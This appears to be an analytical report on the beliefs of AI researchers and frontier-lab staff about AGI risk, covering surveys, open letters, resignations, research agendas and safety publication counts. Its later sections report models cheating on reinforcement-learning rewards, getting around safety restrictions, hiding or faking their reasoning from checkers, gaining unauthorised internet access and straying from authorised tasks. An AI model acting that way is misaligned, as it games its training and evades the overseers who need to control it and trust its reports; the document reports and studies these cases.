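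The paper shows a wide range of opinions, but this doesn't necessarily mean that individual researchers are uncertain. If half of a laboratory were sure that AGI is coming and the other half were sure that it isn't, their opinions would differ sharply even though no one had any doubts.

The 2025 interviews about automated AI research seem to show the opposite. Staff at frontier laboratories, who are about as close to the technology as anyone, were more inclined than academics to expect explosive growth. One of them told Field and colleagues that academics seemed less "clued in" than many politicians.

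The interviewees attributed the difference in views between laboratory staff and academics to inside knowledge, who goes into the job, and money. These explanations have different implications. If inside knowledge fully explains the difference, academics should adopt the laboratory staff's views as the evidence becomes public, and people who leave a laboratory should keep those views. If people who already hold those views are simply more likely to apply, the difference should exist before anyone is hired.

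If researchers are confident because they own part of the company, they should become less confident after they leave and sell their shares. The four former laboratory researchers in the interviews held more mixed views than current staff about how clear the path to automated research was. The financial explanation could account for this difference, but so could doubters being more likely to resign, and four people are too few to tell which is right.

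AI researchers may have a personal stake in the technology as well as a corporate one. According to a summary of 80,000 Hours' *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe*, many people in AI circles believe that those who own no share of the leading companies will be badly off in the future economy. Anyone who believes this has a reason to join a laboratory quickly and to keep believing it after joining.

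A laboratory researcher told Field and colleagues that academics avoid talking about losing control of AI for fear of losing funding. Academics may therefore have a financial reason to appear sceptical.

Laboratory staff also don't fit clearly into MacKenzie's scheme. Many own shares in their employer, so they are both builders and promoters. His missile engineers were judging a system they had built and measured, whereas the interviewees were predicting what a whole industry would do over several years. Knowing today's models well may give them little reason to be modest about those predictions.

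One scientist at a frontier laboratory was fairly sure that AI would come to improve itself, but had no idea what would follow. The scientist compared that moment to an event horizon, the boundary of a black hole that nobody can see past.

A fairer test would be to ask everyone the same narrow question. Before a safety trial, a company's engineers, its sales staff and outside critics could each estimate how often a particular model will shut down when instructed, and say how sure they are. If MacKenzie's pattern holds for AI, the sales staff would be the most confident, and researchers could use the trial's results to check whether that confidence was justified.

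Nobody appears to have published an ethnography of a frontier laboratory as long or as close as Forsythe's. The companies have secrets to protect, and O'Donovan and colleagues expect it to become harder to hear from researchers as more of the field moves into industry. Ethnographers can gain access by working for a technology company, but Crooked Timber's *Observers Observed* (2023) notes that in-house research teams often have no say over products, and that companies can use them to rubber-stamp decisions already made. For now, journalists such as Sun do much of the observing, but they see people at parties and over dinner, and seldom in meetings about whether to release a model.

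### Researchers in China and elsewhere

If surroundings shape what researchers find obvious, researchers with similar technical training should see advanced AI differently from country to country. The available accounts suggest that they do, although most of these accounts come from short visits.

*Mandate of AI* is a first-hand account of a nine-day tour of almost every major Chinese laboratory in April 2026. Many of the researchers focused on the technology with "almost monastic intensity" and, unlike many of their counterparts in Silicon Valley, did not seem to think that the fate of humanity was theirs to worry about. In the 2025 interviews, a professor from China similarly said that Chinese companies want to use AI to make money and that people on the social network Weibo think an intelligence explosion is impossible or years away.

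Institutions may explain part of this. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), written after a large AI conference in Shanghai, finds that leading Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of complying with rules rather than as a research topic. Regulators care mainly about the output of AI systems, especially on politics, and much less about whether people could lose control of them. Engineers who spend their days on output have little occasion to think about loss of control. This evidence is limited, though, because researchers may not share their private fears with a group of foreign writers.

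Concern about losing control of AI exists in China. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024), a study of documents, found that Chinese scholars and policymakers discuss deception, self-replication and intelligence explosions, and that an influential minority of scholars has raised existential risk. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences wrote that the main obstacle to humans and AI living together is humans. Because the study draws on people who chose to write about the subject, it shows that the concern has respectable supporters but not how many engineers share it.

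China's AI companies long put practical uses first, and Baidu's chief executive once predicted that AGI would take until at least 2034. But according to *China may move toward US path on AI as firms poach employees* (2026), recruits from American companies are bringing those companies' goal of building AGI with them. One recruit, a former OpenAI researcher who is now Tencent's chief AI scientist, wants to found a long-term AGI organisation in China. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) describes AGI-Next, a Beijing summit in January 2026 where he and the heads of several Chinese laboratories spoke.

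This belief seems to have spread with the people who hold it, much as Ahmed and colleagues found in AI safety, but it could equally be a response to better models. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that more and more Chinese scientists see self-improving AI as a promising route to AGI, and they could have reached that conclusion by watching the technology, without influence from Silicon Valley.

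Song-Chun Zhu, a computer scientist who returned to China after decades in the United States, distrusts the American account of the AI race. In *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, he describes the race as both a technological competition and a struggle to control the narrative. He argues that international capital flowing to the United States pays for research there and widens its lead. If so, predictions of imminent AGI that attract investors would help bring about the predicted progress.

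The translation of Zhu's essay also shows how easily wording could distort a survey. The Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean general-purpose AI, a much less dramatic idea. A survey asking Chinese researchers whether *tongyong rengong zhineng* is inevitable might find much more agreement than one asking about AGI in English, even if both groups expect the same thing.

There is even less evidence from other countries. The few interviewees with experience of Germany and Britain described similar scepticism about an intelligence explosion. The UCL survey reached 714 people working in 47 low- and middle-income countries. About 60% of them were in China or India, leaving roughly 290 across the other 45. O'Donovan and colleagues haven't published those people's answers separately.

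## What laboratory staff have said in public

Without a long ethnography of a frontier laboratory, outsiders know its staff mostly from what they choose to publish. Since 2023, laboratory staff have signed open letters, resigned publicly and posted their own estimates of the danger from advanced AI.

The first three letters came from outside groups. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns on large-scale risks, published the call for a six-month pause that Bengio signed. In May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that the risk of extinction from AI deserves the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute asked for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

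The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed only the one-sentence statement. It contained no specific request, whereas meeting the requests in the other two would have stopped their most important work. The number of people who sign a letter, and who they are, depends a great deal on what it requests.

### The wording of "Pacing the Frontier"

The fourth letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared on 28 July 2026, about a week after OpenAI revealed the break-in at Hugging Face. Only employees of companies that build frontier models signed it. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise it.

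It opens with the hope that AI "could help create a dramatically better future", then turns to the danger that automated AI research will advance faster than humans can control. The next paragraph explains why no company or country wants to slow down alone. It then asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development.

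The signers were therefore asking for a way to slow AI development, without saying that anyone should use it yet. Some news reports left out this distinction. The Straits Times' *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare, leaders warn*, an AFP story, for example, described a petition for government help in slowing the release of the most advanced models.

Mowshowitz supports the letter and admires its drafting. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, he points out that the letter separates preparing to act from acting, avoids the word "pause", and doesn't spell out the existential threats. He also concludes that many employees are "terrified" of what might happen next, but the signatures are poor evidence of this, because people could sign without being terrified or holding any particular view of those threats.

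The website listed 1,171 signatories and 76 comments on 29 July, so about one signer in fifteen had given a reason. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared self-improving AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that people must coordinate to slow the race to survive. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and could do more harm than good. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that he signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

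Others disagreed about who should act. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, would like the laboratories to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI doesn't know what form the tools should take and hopes they won't become excessive. Christian Ryan of Anthropic, who is not American, wants the United States to support the effort for the sake of "the liberties of the free world". Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said he didn't know whether or when slowing down would be necessary, but that having no plan for it would be negligent.

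In the total of 1,171, Gao and Sawyer count the same.

Several comments contain both views of advanced AI. Shantanu Jain of OpenAI recalled that in four years the field had gone from people's first encounter with an AI that understood language to "superhuman feats of software engineering" and breakthroughs in mathematics. He then described the pressure on companies and countries to keep pushing. Will Yager of Anthropic compared AI to splitting the atom, with immense benefits and risks.

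### Who signed, and who didn't

The signatories are unusually senior. Amodei signed with his Anthropic co-founders Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Benjamin Mann and Chris Olah. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, also signed, as did Meta's chief AI scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Google's head of AI safety and alignment, Anca Dragan. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, told Fortune (2026) that such agreement between rival companies was striking.

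The number of signatures grew from SiliconANGLE's (2026) count of 1,134 on the first day to nearly 1,400 by 9 September. To see what share of employees this was, Andrew Trask, who founded the non-profit OpenMined, divided the signatures from three companies by the number of people who listed each company as their employer on LinkedIn. Mowshowitz reproduces his figures from the evening of 28 July:

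| Company | Staff on LinkedIn | Signatures | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5,567 | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 10,473 | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google/DeepMind | 10,219 | 199 | 1.9% |
| All three | 26,259 | 1,095 | 4.2% |

These percentages are rough. Trask counted signatures by searching the web page for each company's name, which could also count stray mentions. The LinkedIn totals include lawyers, recruiters and sales staff, but most people want to know the views of technical staff. If 1,500 of Anthropic's employees were researchers and engineers, and 450 of its signatures came from them, 30% of its technical staff would have signed, three times the share in the table. No company has published the figures needed to calculate that share accurately.

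Anthropic's employees were about three times as likely to sign the letter as OpenAI's. Anthropic may attract people who worry more, since its founders left OpenAI partly over safety. Signing was also very safe there, because the chief executive had signed and the company endorsed the letter. OpenAI endorsed it too, though Altman didn't sign. Mowshowitz noticed that SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, was missing. Its engineers may be less worried, or they may have thought that signing would harm their careers.

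A missing signature is weak evidence of a person's views, as Altman's case shows. In an interview released the day the letter came out, he said that developers might have to pace AI so that society could catch up. He wanted to avoid anything that felt like collusion between laboratories or regulation designed to suit them. He agreed with much of the letter, but a table of signatures doesn't distinguish him from an employee who thinks the whole subject is nonsense. Some of the other 96% presumably found the letter too weak, and hundreds of people signed later.

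At least about 4% of staff at these companies therefore want the option of slowing down, but the letter doesn't establish an upper limit.

### Coxon's resignation

Employees had left over safety before. When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in 2024, he said he had long disagreed with its leaders about the company's core priorities, according to The American Bazaar. He now leads safety research at Anthropic. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reported, alongside similar warnings, that an Anthropic researcher left in February 2026, partly to write poetry. Fortune (2026) counted the next case as at least the fifth notable safety-related exit or mass statement from the laboratories since 2023.

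Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, resigned after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. On 8 September 2026 he posted on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that the people who build AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade is over. Within days, more than 100 million people had seen his posts.

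Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI had not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while people at Anthropic understood them but felt they had to win the race because they trusted nobody else to behave responsibly. He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he feared what competitive pressure would lead to.

Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment lead, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was doing what it could but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He added that the risk from present models was low, as quoted in TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026). Coxon told CNN that current models posed no risk of extinction. Both were worried about much more capable systems that could emerge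 once AI improves itself.

Some news reports misstated Hubinger's estimate. Scripps News' *‘Gambling with our lives’* gave it as under 10%, when he had written over 10%. The summary of Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* applied his 10% to "this decade", which shortened the period from ten years to about three. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns*, noted that the figure was close to the 10% median for humans losing control of AI in AI Impacts' 2022 survey. But Hubinger's estimate was far more alarming, because it covered only the deaths of all humans within ten years, while the survey question set no deadline and also counted severe disempowerment.

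Other laboratory staff soon expressed similar concerns. Samuel Marks, who leads an AI oversight team at Anthropic, wrote that developers believe their technology could cause extinction or something similarly bad, and that more senior employees are generally more concerned. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said companies needed to slow down. Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was worried AI would kill everyone. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's centre for testing AI, now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

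None of this shows how many of their colleagues agree. Coxon and Marks both made claims about what AI developers in general believe, without giving a count to support them. Also, an engineer who sees a 0.1% chance that AI will kill everyone and one who sees a 50% chance can both say that it "could". Coxon's description of OpenAI suggests that many of the people building AI are less troubled than he is.

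The July letter gives some support to Marks's claim about seniority, since far more than 4% of the best-known people signed it. But Mowshowitz thinks the organisers concentrated on senior staff, which would produce the same pattern.

Open dissent from inside the laboratories is hard to find, and no named colleague appears to have disputed Hubinger's figure in public. The clearest rejection came from a Pentagon official, who called the warning a "doom loop" (Constantin, *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*, 2026). Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, was more hesitant than Coxon. Hours before the resignation, he wrote that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast, and that he was "honestly not sure" (Slashdot, *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings*, 2026). Employees who think the danger is tiny may prefer not to contradict a senior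 colleague in front of 100 million people.

Private messages offer a rare way to check what staff say in public. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), an Irish Times reprint of a New York Times report, quotes one Anthropic employee telling a group chat that Coxon had written "what we've all been saying". Another thought it was good that he had taken the group chat public. The reporters spoke to a dozen employees of several companies, six of whom said that staff were urging top executives to pause. Some staff joked that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed. At least in these circles, people were saying the same things in private as in public, but employees who join a chat about AI risk are not a random sample.

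### Models that staff don't want released

By November the debate had shifted to unreleased models. Mills reported in Axios on 24 November that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believe their companies' strongest models can be released safely. Her sources described models that were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests.

Some laboratory staff have given two technical reasons for concern about losing control of AI. The first is that more capable models get better at earning rewards in reinforcement learning by cheating, including by getting around safety restrictions. The second is that researchers rely on reading a model's written reasoning to catch dangerous plans, but the most advanced models sometimes hide that reasoning or write a misleading version for the people checking it. One researcher expected that models smarter than people would "be able to trick us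 successfully".

Some sources thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted companies to stop training new models. There was also a debate about whether companies should keep future frontier models internal and let outsiders benefit from them only through products. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports the researchers' warning that internal use also carries risks. A model can escape from a laboratory even if no one releases it, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

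OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson agreed that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", said the company might hold back even if doing so hurt it, and added that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security. Neither company denied that its staff were worried, and neither addressed a further complaint from several employees that executives have lost touch with how severe the risks are.

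Anonymous sources can be franker than named ones because their employers can't easily punish them, but readers don't know whether these sources train models, test them or work in another department. Two dozen sources is a lot for a news story but few compared with the roughly 16,000 people who work at Anthropic and OpenAI by Trask's figures. Some of the sources worked at neither company. The report is good evidence of a serious dispute inside both companies, but "many employees" is the sources' impression of their colleagues, whom nobody has polled.

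### Why people stay

Engineers who think their work might help to kill everyone may still do it partly because they consider a good outcome more likely. Someone who puts the risk at 10% sees a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe, and may also expect cures for diseases and many other benefits. Even Coxon stressed those benefits when he spoke to the BBC, according to Ekonomist's *Yapay zeka çalışanları hızlı ilerlemeden korkuyor*. Large benefits are a reason to build AI eventually, but they don't explain why it has to be built at the current speed, and Marks wrote that many staff desperately want to slow down.

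He attributed the speed to commercial incentives and to developers' belief that they are racing against less responsible rivals. An incident in early 2026 shows why people find that belief convincing. After Anthropic refused some military uses of Claude on safety grounds, the US Defense Department cut its use of the model. Hours later, as Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grow* (2026) recounts, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, so the department still had a supplier.

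Whether this justifies joining a race to superintelligence depends on how much each new competitor speeds it up. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% if a careful company gets there first and 20% if a careless one does. If the careful company stays out of the race, the risk is 20%. If it joins and has an even chance of winning, the risk falls to 15%. But competition also makes both companies hurry. If the hurry adds two percentage points, the risk is 17% and joining still helps. If it adds eight, the risk is 23% and joining makes things worse.

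Nobody knows the real numbers, and people who work at a laboratory have a reason to prefer the ones that justify their jobs. The staff of every company can also believe that theirs is the careful one. Coxon told Axios that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify pressing ahead (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026).

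Safety researchers have a better reason for staying, since they need access to the most dangerous models to test them. Marks said he works at Anthropic because he hopes to make extinction less likely. Leike's move from one laboratory to another fits the same reasoning. Pachocki has argued that making later AI safe will require more powerful AI. But he also thinks racing towards self-improving systems is risky, and he favours binding rules.

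This reason applied less to Coxon, whose job was making models more capable. It is also weaker for safety researchers whose findings never delay a model, since their presence may mostly reassure customers and colleagues. When Pamela Mishkin, formerly of OpenAI, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, she asked those who remain to think about "how to use your leverage in staying." The group wants employees to work together to hold companies to their safety commitments.

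Coxon raised the least flattering reason when he asked his former colleagues whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway". Sun found that many laboratory researchers reason this way, and one person's departure probably wouldn't change the outcome much. One vote probably wouldn't change an election either, but people don't usually conclude that voters as a group have no influence.

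### Do warnings sell shares?

Critics have a simpler explanation for the laboratories' warnings: describing a technology as dangerous enough to end the world makes it attractive to investors. The timing gives them some grounds for suspicion. Within two weeks in June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published warnings about the speed of AI progress, released their most powerful models yet and filed confidential papers for share offerings, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks*. By September, analysts were discussing a valuation of nearly $2 trillion for Anthropic.

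A second version of the charge is that the leading companies want regulation because it would keep out smaller rivals. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, accuses technology companies of saying one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and points to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits. His evidence fits hypocrisy better than a plan to use regulation against smaller rivals, because a company that wanted rules to protect its position would have less reason to fight them.

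The speakers' sincerity can be judged more fairly by what they gave up. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before his first shares in the company would have become his to keep. If he had wanted to profit from exciting investors about Anthropic, he could have waited until November. He still owns shares in OpenAI, so general excitement about AI could benefit him, but he also accused OpenAI of irresponsibility in front of a very large audience. Hinton also gave up a job, though at 75 he was near the end of his career.

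Hubinger and Marks kept their jobs, and there is no sign that Anthropic punished them. When CNN asked the company for comment, it pointed to Hubinger's follow-up post. Hubinger and Marks seem to have suffered less for their statements than Coxon did for his. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes how, before their share offerings, OpenAI and Anthropic needed to persuade investors that business was sound and governments that the risks were acceptable. Hubinger, a senior employee, did not help with either when he said that Anthropic has no plan for controlling the product it intends to build, so his statement would be odd advertising. The warnings also gave support to politicians such as Senator Bernie Sanders, who has introduced a bill to ban superintelligence until a regulator sets safety rules.

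Signing the July letter required the least sacrifice, at least at the two companies that endorsed it. Hundreds of signatures from Anthropic are weaker evidence of conviction than one resignation, but stronger evidence of how widely people share a mild version of the concern.

The employees spoke to Mills after Anthropic had gone public, so any who held its shares could lose money by frightening investors. On the day her report appeared, the shares fell below their offer price for the first time in premarket trading, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI*. The fall may have had other causes, but the employees seem unlikely to have expected to profit from complaining anonymously that their companies' best products were unfit for sale.

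So the marketing charge is plausible for some corporate announcements but weak for the individuals who lost something, or risked losing something, by speaking. It also concerns only motives. A company can exaggerate a real danger for profit, and Coxon can be sincere but mistaken.

The personal risks that make some speakers credible probably keep others quiet. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a non-profit that lobbies for regulation, said that for a very long time people in the field were scared of seeming too alarmist or extreme. An engineer with unvested shares and a mortgage might share all of Coxon's fears and never post about them. A colleague who thinks those fears absurd might be silent too, since he has no letter to sign that says so.

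## How the two views shape what researchers work on

Researchers who never sign an open letter about AI still choose what to work on. If fear of losing control affects those choices, researchers who become afraid should change their projects, but a change of mind should make little difference if they would do the same work under either view.

### From a belief to a research field

Concern about AI safety led Jacob Tsimerman, a number theorist at the University of Toronto, to co-found a research group. In 2025 he co-wrote a paper on "omnicidal" futures, in which AI kills most or all of humanity. In July 2026 he won the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, and announced that he would work on safety at OpenAI. He considers AI safety the most important question of our time, according to BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize*. Jackson reports in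 *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit* that in September, instead of joining OpenAI, Tsimerman founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute with Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, provided the first $10 million, and the institute plans to bring up to 30 mathematics professors to the San Francisco area for a semester (Hemmadi, 2026, *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*). If the professors publish papers, some students will read them and apply to join, already convinced that the problem is urgent. The students' work will then make the field look larger and more respectable to the next funder.

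Funding can also draw researchers to safety work before they worry about AI. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes how a safety research organisation raised enough in one year to expand its research considerably. A new graduate might take a job there because it pays well and only later come to share her colleagues' worries. Her career record would look the same as that of someone who joined out of fear.

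Researchers who give something up to change subjects are better evidence that belief came before the choice of work. Mike Winer left a promising career in physics in 2024 to join the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit with eight employees, because he feared a catastrophe. Antena 3's *Un geniu al fizicii lucrează la formula care ar putea opri apocalipsa*, a Romanian summary of a New York Times report, adds that critics see Berkeley's safety community as an echo chamber whose members share houses and an office building and make similarly grim predictions. Winer was worried before he moved to Berkeley, though the community there may have made him more worried.

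But newspapers rarely profile physicists who share Winer's fear and carry on with physics. Many people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* kept building the models they were worried about, so believing AI is dangerous does not always change what a person works on.

### Sutton's agents and Bengio's predictor

Sutton and Bengio both think today's language models are the wrong basis for advanced AI and are trying to replace them with very different machines.

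Sutton said in a 2022 keynote that researchers should focus on "the prize" of understanding intelligence well enough to create, or become, beings of greater intelligence (Amii's *Richard Sutton's AI Week Keynote*). In July 2026 he founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. Both had left another start-up because they wanted to rethink deep learning, the technique behind today's models, from the ground up (The Indian Express' *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton's new venture is a bet against today's AI models*).

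A language model learns mainly from a fixed collection of data, and most of its training takes place before release. Oak Lab's agents would keep learning from experience. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* explains the reasoning, which Sutton and Javed call the "big world hypothesis". The world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulation of it, so an agent's picture of the world is always approximate and the agent has to keep updating it. For example, a delivery robot with last year's map would learn that a bridge was closed when it got there, and would change its routes without engineers having to retrain it.

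Sutton also wants agents to reward themselves for learning, much as a baby drops a toy after learning all it can from it and crawls to the next one. Jin (2026) reports in *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that Sutton described this idea to journalists in Shanghai. He also talked about a "robot kindergarten" in Beijing, a joint project of his non-profit, where robots will learn by trial and error for months. The hope is to raise them to maturity and then help them join human society. This fits his argument for succession, in which AIs are humanity's offspring.

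Bengio's organisation, LawZero, has almost the opposite aim. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes a "Scientist AI" that estimates how likely things are and has no goals of its own. Bengio's team argues that today's training can create unwanted goals. A model that imitates human writing may pick up human drives, and a model rewarded for pleasing users may learn to flatter or deceive them.

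LawZero addresses each problem with a design choice. The first is to teach the system the difference between "someone claimed X" and "X is true". If its training data contains a thousand stories in which a robot begs not to be switched off, the system should conclude that people write such stories, rather than learn to imitate the robot.

The second is never to reward the system for the effects of its answers. Suppose an AI system publishes a forecast that a bank has a 90% chance of failing. Customers panic and withdraw their money, and the bank fails. If the system were rewarded whenever a published forecast came true, it could learn to make frightening forecasts. LawZero's method rewards a hypothesis only for how well it explains the evidence, so the system would get no reward for causing a panic. Separate code, which people can inspect, would handle actions such as web searches, and a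 guardrail would block any answer whose estimated risk was too high.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), by Bengio's team, argues mathematically that, under certain conditions, training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous system. To cause serious harm, the system would have to be dishonest in a coordinated way across many separate answers, and nothing in the training would push it to do that. But a real system might not meet the conditions. Even an honest predictor could help a criminal who asks which of his plans is most likely to work, so the guardrail would have to catch such questions.

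| | Sutton's Oak Lab | Bengio's LawZero |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI does | Acts and learns from the results | Estimates probabilities |
| Its goals | Rewards, including one for learning | None of its own |
| Objection to imitating people | It prevents real discovery | It can pass on human drives |
| Type of organisation | Company | Non-profit |

In the third row, Sutton and Bengio both reject having machines imitate people, but for different reasons. Sutton thinks a machine that imitates people can't judge its own ideas and so can't discover anything new, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*. Bengio worries that such a machine will become too much like us.

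Bengio's case is good evidence that a belief can redirect research, because his views changed before his research did. In a statement quoted in Verdict's *Yoshua Bengio launches LawZero to advance safe-by-design AI*, he called LawZero "the result of the new scientific direction I undertook in 2023" and said he took that direction because of how fast private laboratories were advancing.

Sutton's designs are harder to trace to his pride in AI, because they follow from his decades of work on reinforcement learning. An agent that keeps changing after its safety tests may no longer behave as it did during them, which would trouble anyone who wants to stay in control. Sutton welcomes AI as a successor, and this mainly removes a reason for him to avoid such agents. He counts LeCun's new company among those that focus on learning from experience, although LeCun wants machines to obey people. Researchers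 with very different hopes for AI can therefore pursue similar technical approaches.

The people who fund the research may have still other motives. LawZero began in 2025 with nearly $30 million from donors, several of whom also fund work on long-term risks, according to The Decoder's *Yoshua Bengio launches LawZero to develop safe AI systems*. In September 2026 Canada and Germany announced up to C$300 million more. The ministers quoted in the announcement by LawZero (2026) mentioned safety, but also jobs and not depending on foreign technology. Sutton told the journalists in Shanghai that he was raising money easily because investors were looking for the next breakthrough after language models, which could lead them to invest in one of his companies whether or not they want a successor to humanity.

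### What researchers want prioritised and what they publish

In its surveys, AI Impacts asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research relative to the current level, defining it as any AI-related research that aims mainly to minimise the risks of AI systems rather than to improve their capabilities. Grace and colleagues report that 49% of respondents wanted it to have more priority in 2016, 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. The first increase is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance, even though only 167 people answered in 2016 and 263 in 2022, but the second could easily be.

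The best recent count of what researchers publish is *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, which covers all 55,794 papers that three leading machine learning conferences accepted from 2019 to 2026. A language model sorted each paper into one of four categories based on its title and abstract.

| Year | Safety papers | Share of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% |
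| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (two conferences) | 999 | 8.3% |

"Safety" here means work on the most capable models and on AI that pursues the wrong aims. Research on fairness is a separate category, as is research on truthfulness and reliability. A paper on biased hiring software would not count as safety here, though it could under the AI Impacts definition.

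The share of AI research that counts as safety work depends heavily on how safety is defined. Georgetown University researchers found that about 2% of AI papers from 2017 to 2022 dealt with safety, according to DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (2024). In the conference count, the share was 0.7% for 2019 to 2022. Georgetown searched far more publications and seems to have included ethics, so its higher figure doesn't mean researchers cared more about losing control.

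Opinions and publications also changed at different times. Support for safety research grew most between 2016 and 2022, but in 2022 only one accepted paper in a hundred was about safety. The share of safety papers nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, after a year in which opinion hardly changed. Researchers may have needed time to act on their concern. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT and its rivals gave them systems to test, which made it much easier to write papers on problems such as chatbots breaking their rules.

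The topics of the safety papers support this explanation. Nearly half are about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) or alignment training. Both could help people keep control of AI, but a company also needs alignment training to sell a chatbot that follows instructions. Only 34 of the 2,328 safety papers are about AI systems that scheme or deceive, and only nine are about "control", which means limiting the damage a model could do if it turned against its users. However, much safety research never goes to these conferences and appears only in reports, preprints or blog posts.

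The count also shows that dedicated safety funders are not responsible for most of the growth. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose full text was available, or 16%, had one. The method misses some links, but even if the true number were twice as high, most of the papers would have none. People with no ties to the community that Ahmed and colleagues studied have taken up many of the same problems.

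In 2023, 70% of researchers wanted more priority for safety, while 1.5% of papers were about it. Researchers can sincerely want more safety work without doing it themselves. For example, in a field of 1,000 researchers, 15 might work on safety and 700 might want more people to do so. If the number working on safety doubled to 30, all 700 would have got what they wanted, and at least 670 of them would still be working on something else.

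Researchers may also have practical reasons to leave the work to others. A doctoral student with three years of funding, for example, has good reason to choose a problem she can finish. In 2023, 57% of survey respondents said that Russell's problem of machines that take requests too literally was harder than other problems in AI, and respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today.

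Publication counts are less informative about companies. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety* (2026) used a language model to sort the titles of 59 posts on OpenAI's blog, 86 on Anthropic's and 233 papers by Google DeepMind. The share about safety was rising at OpenAI and falling at Anthropic. But one commenter objected that frontier laboratories rarely publish research that makes their best models more capable. If a company does ten projects on capabilities and two on safety, and publishes one capabilities project and both safety projects, safety makes up two thirds of its publications but a sixth of its work.

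### When companies have to choose

Companies face the two views most directly when an impressive model misbehaves. From 20 September to 1 October 2026, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, the company reported that it now trains such models without live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

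OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November.

These decisions delayed OpenAI's work, so concern about control affected more than its public statements. But the pause lasted only 11 days, and a newer model was on sale within weeks of the planned release. The company changed how it trains models and when it sells them, but kept its goal of building more capable ones. It is also unclear whether OpenAI shelved the model out of concern about control. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks, which would also put off customers who weren't worried about extinction.

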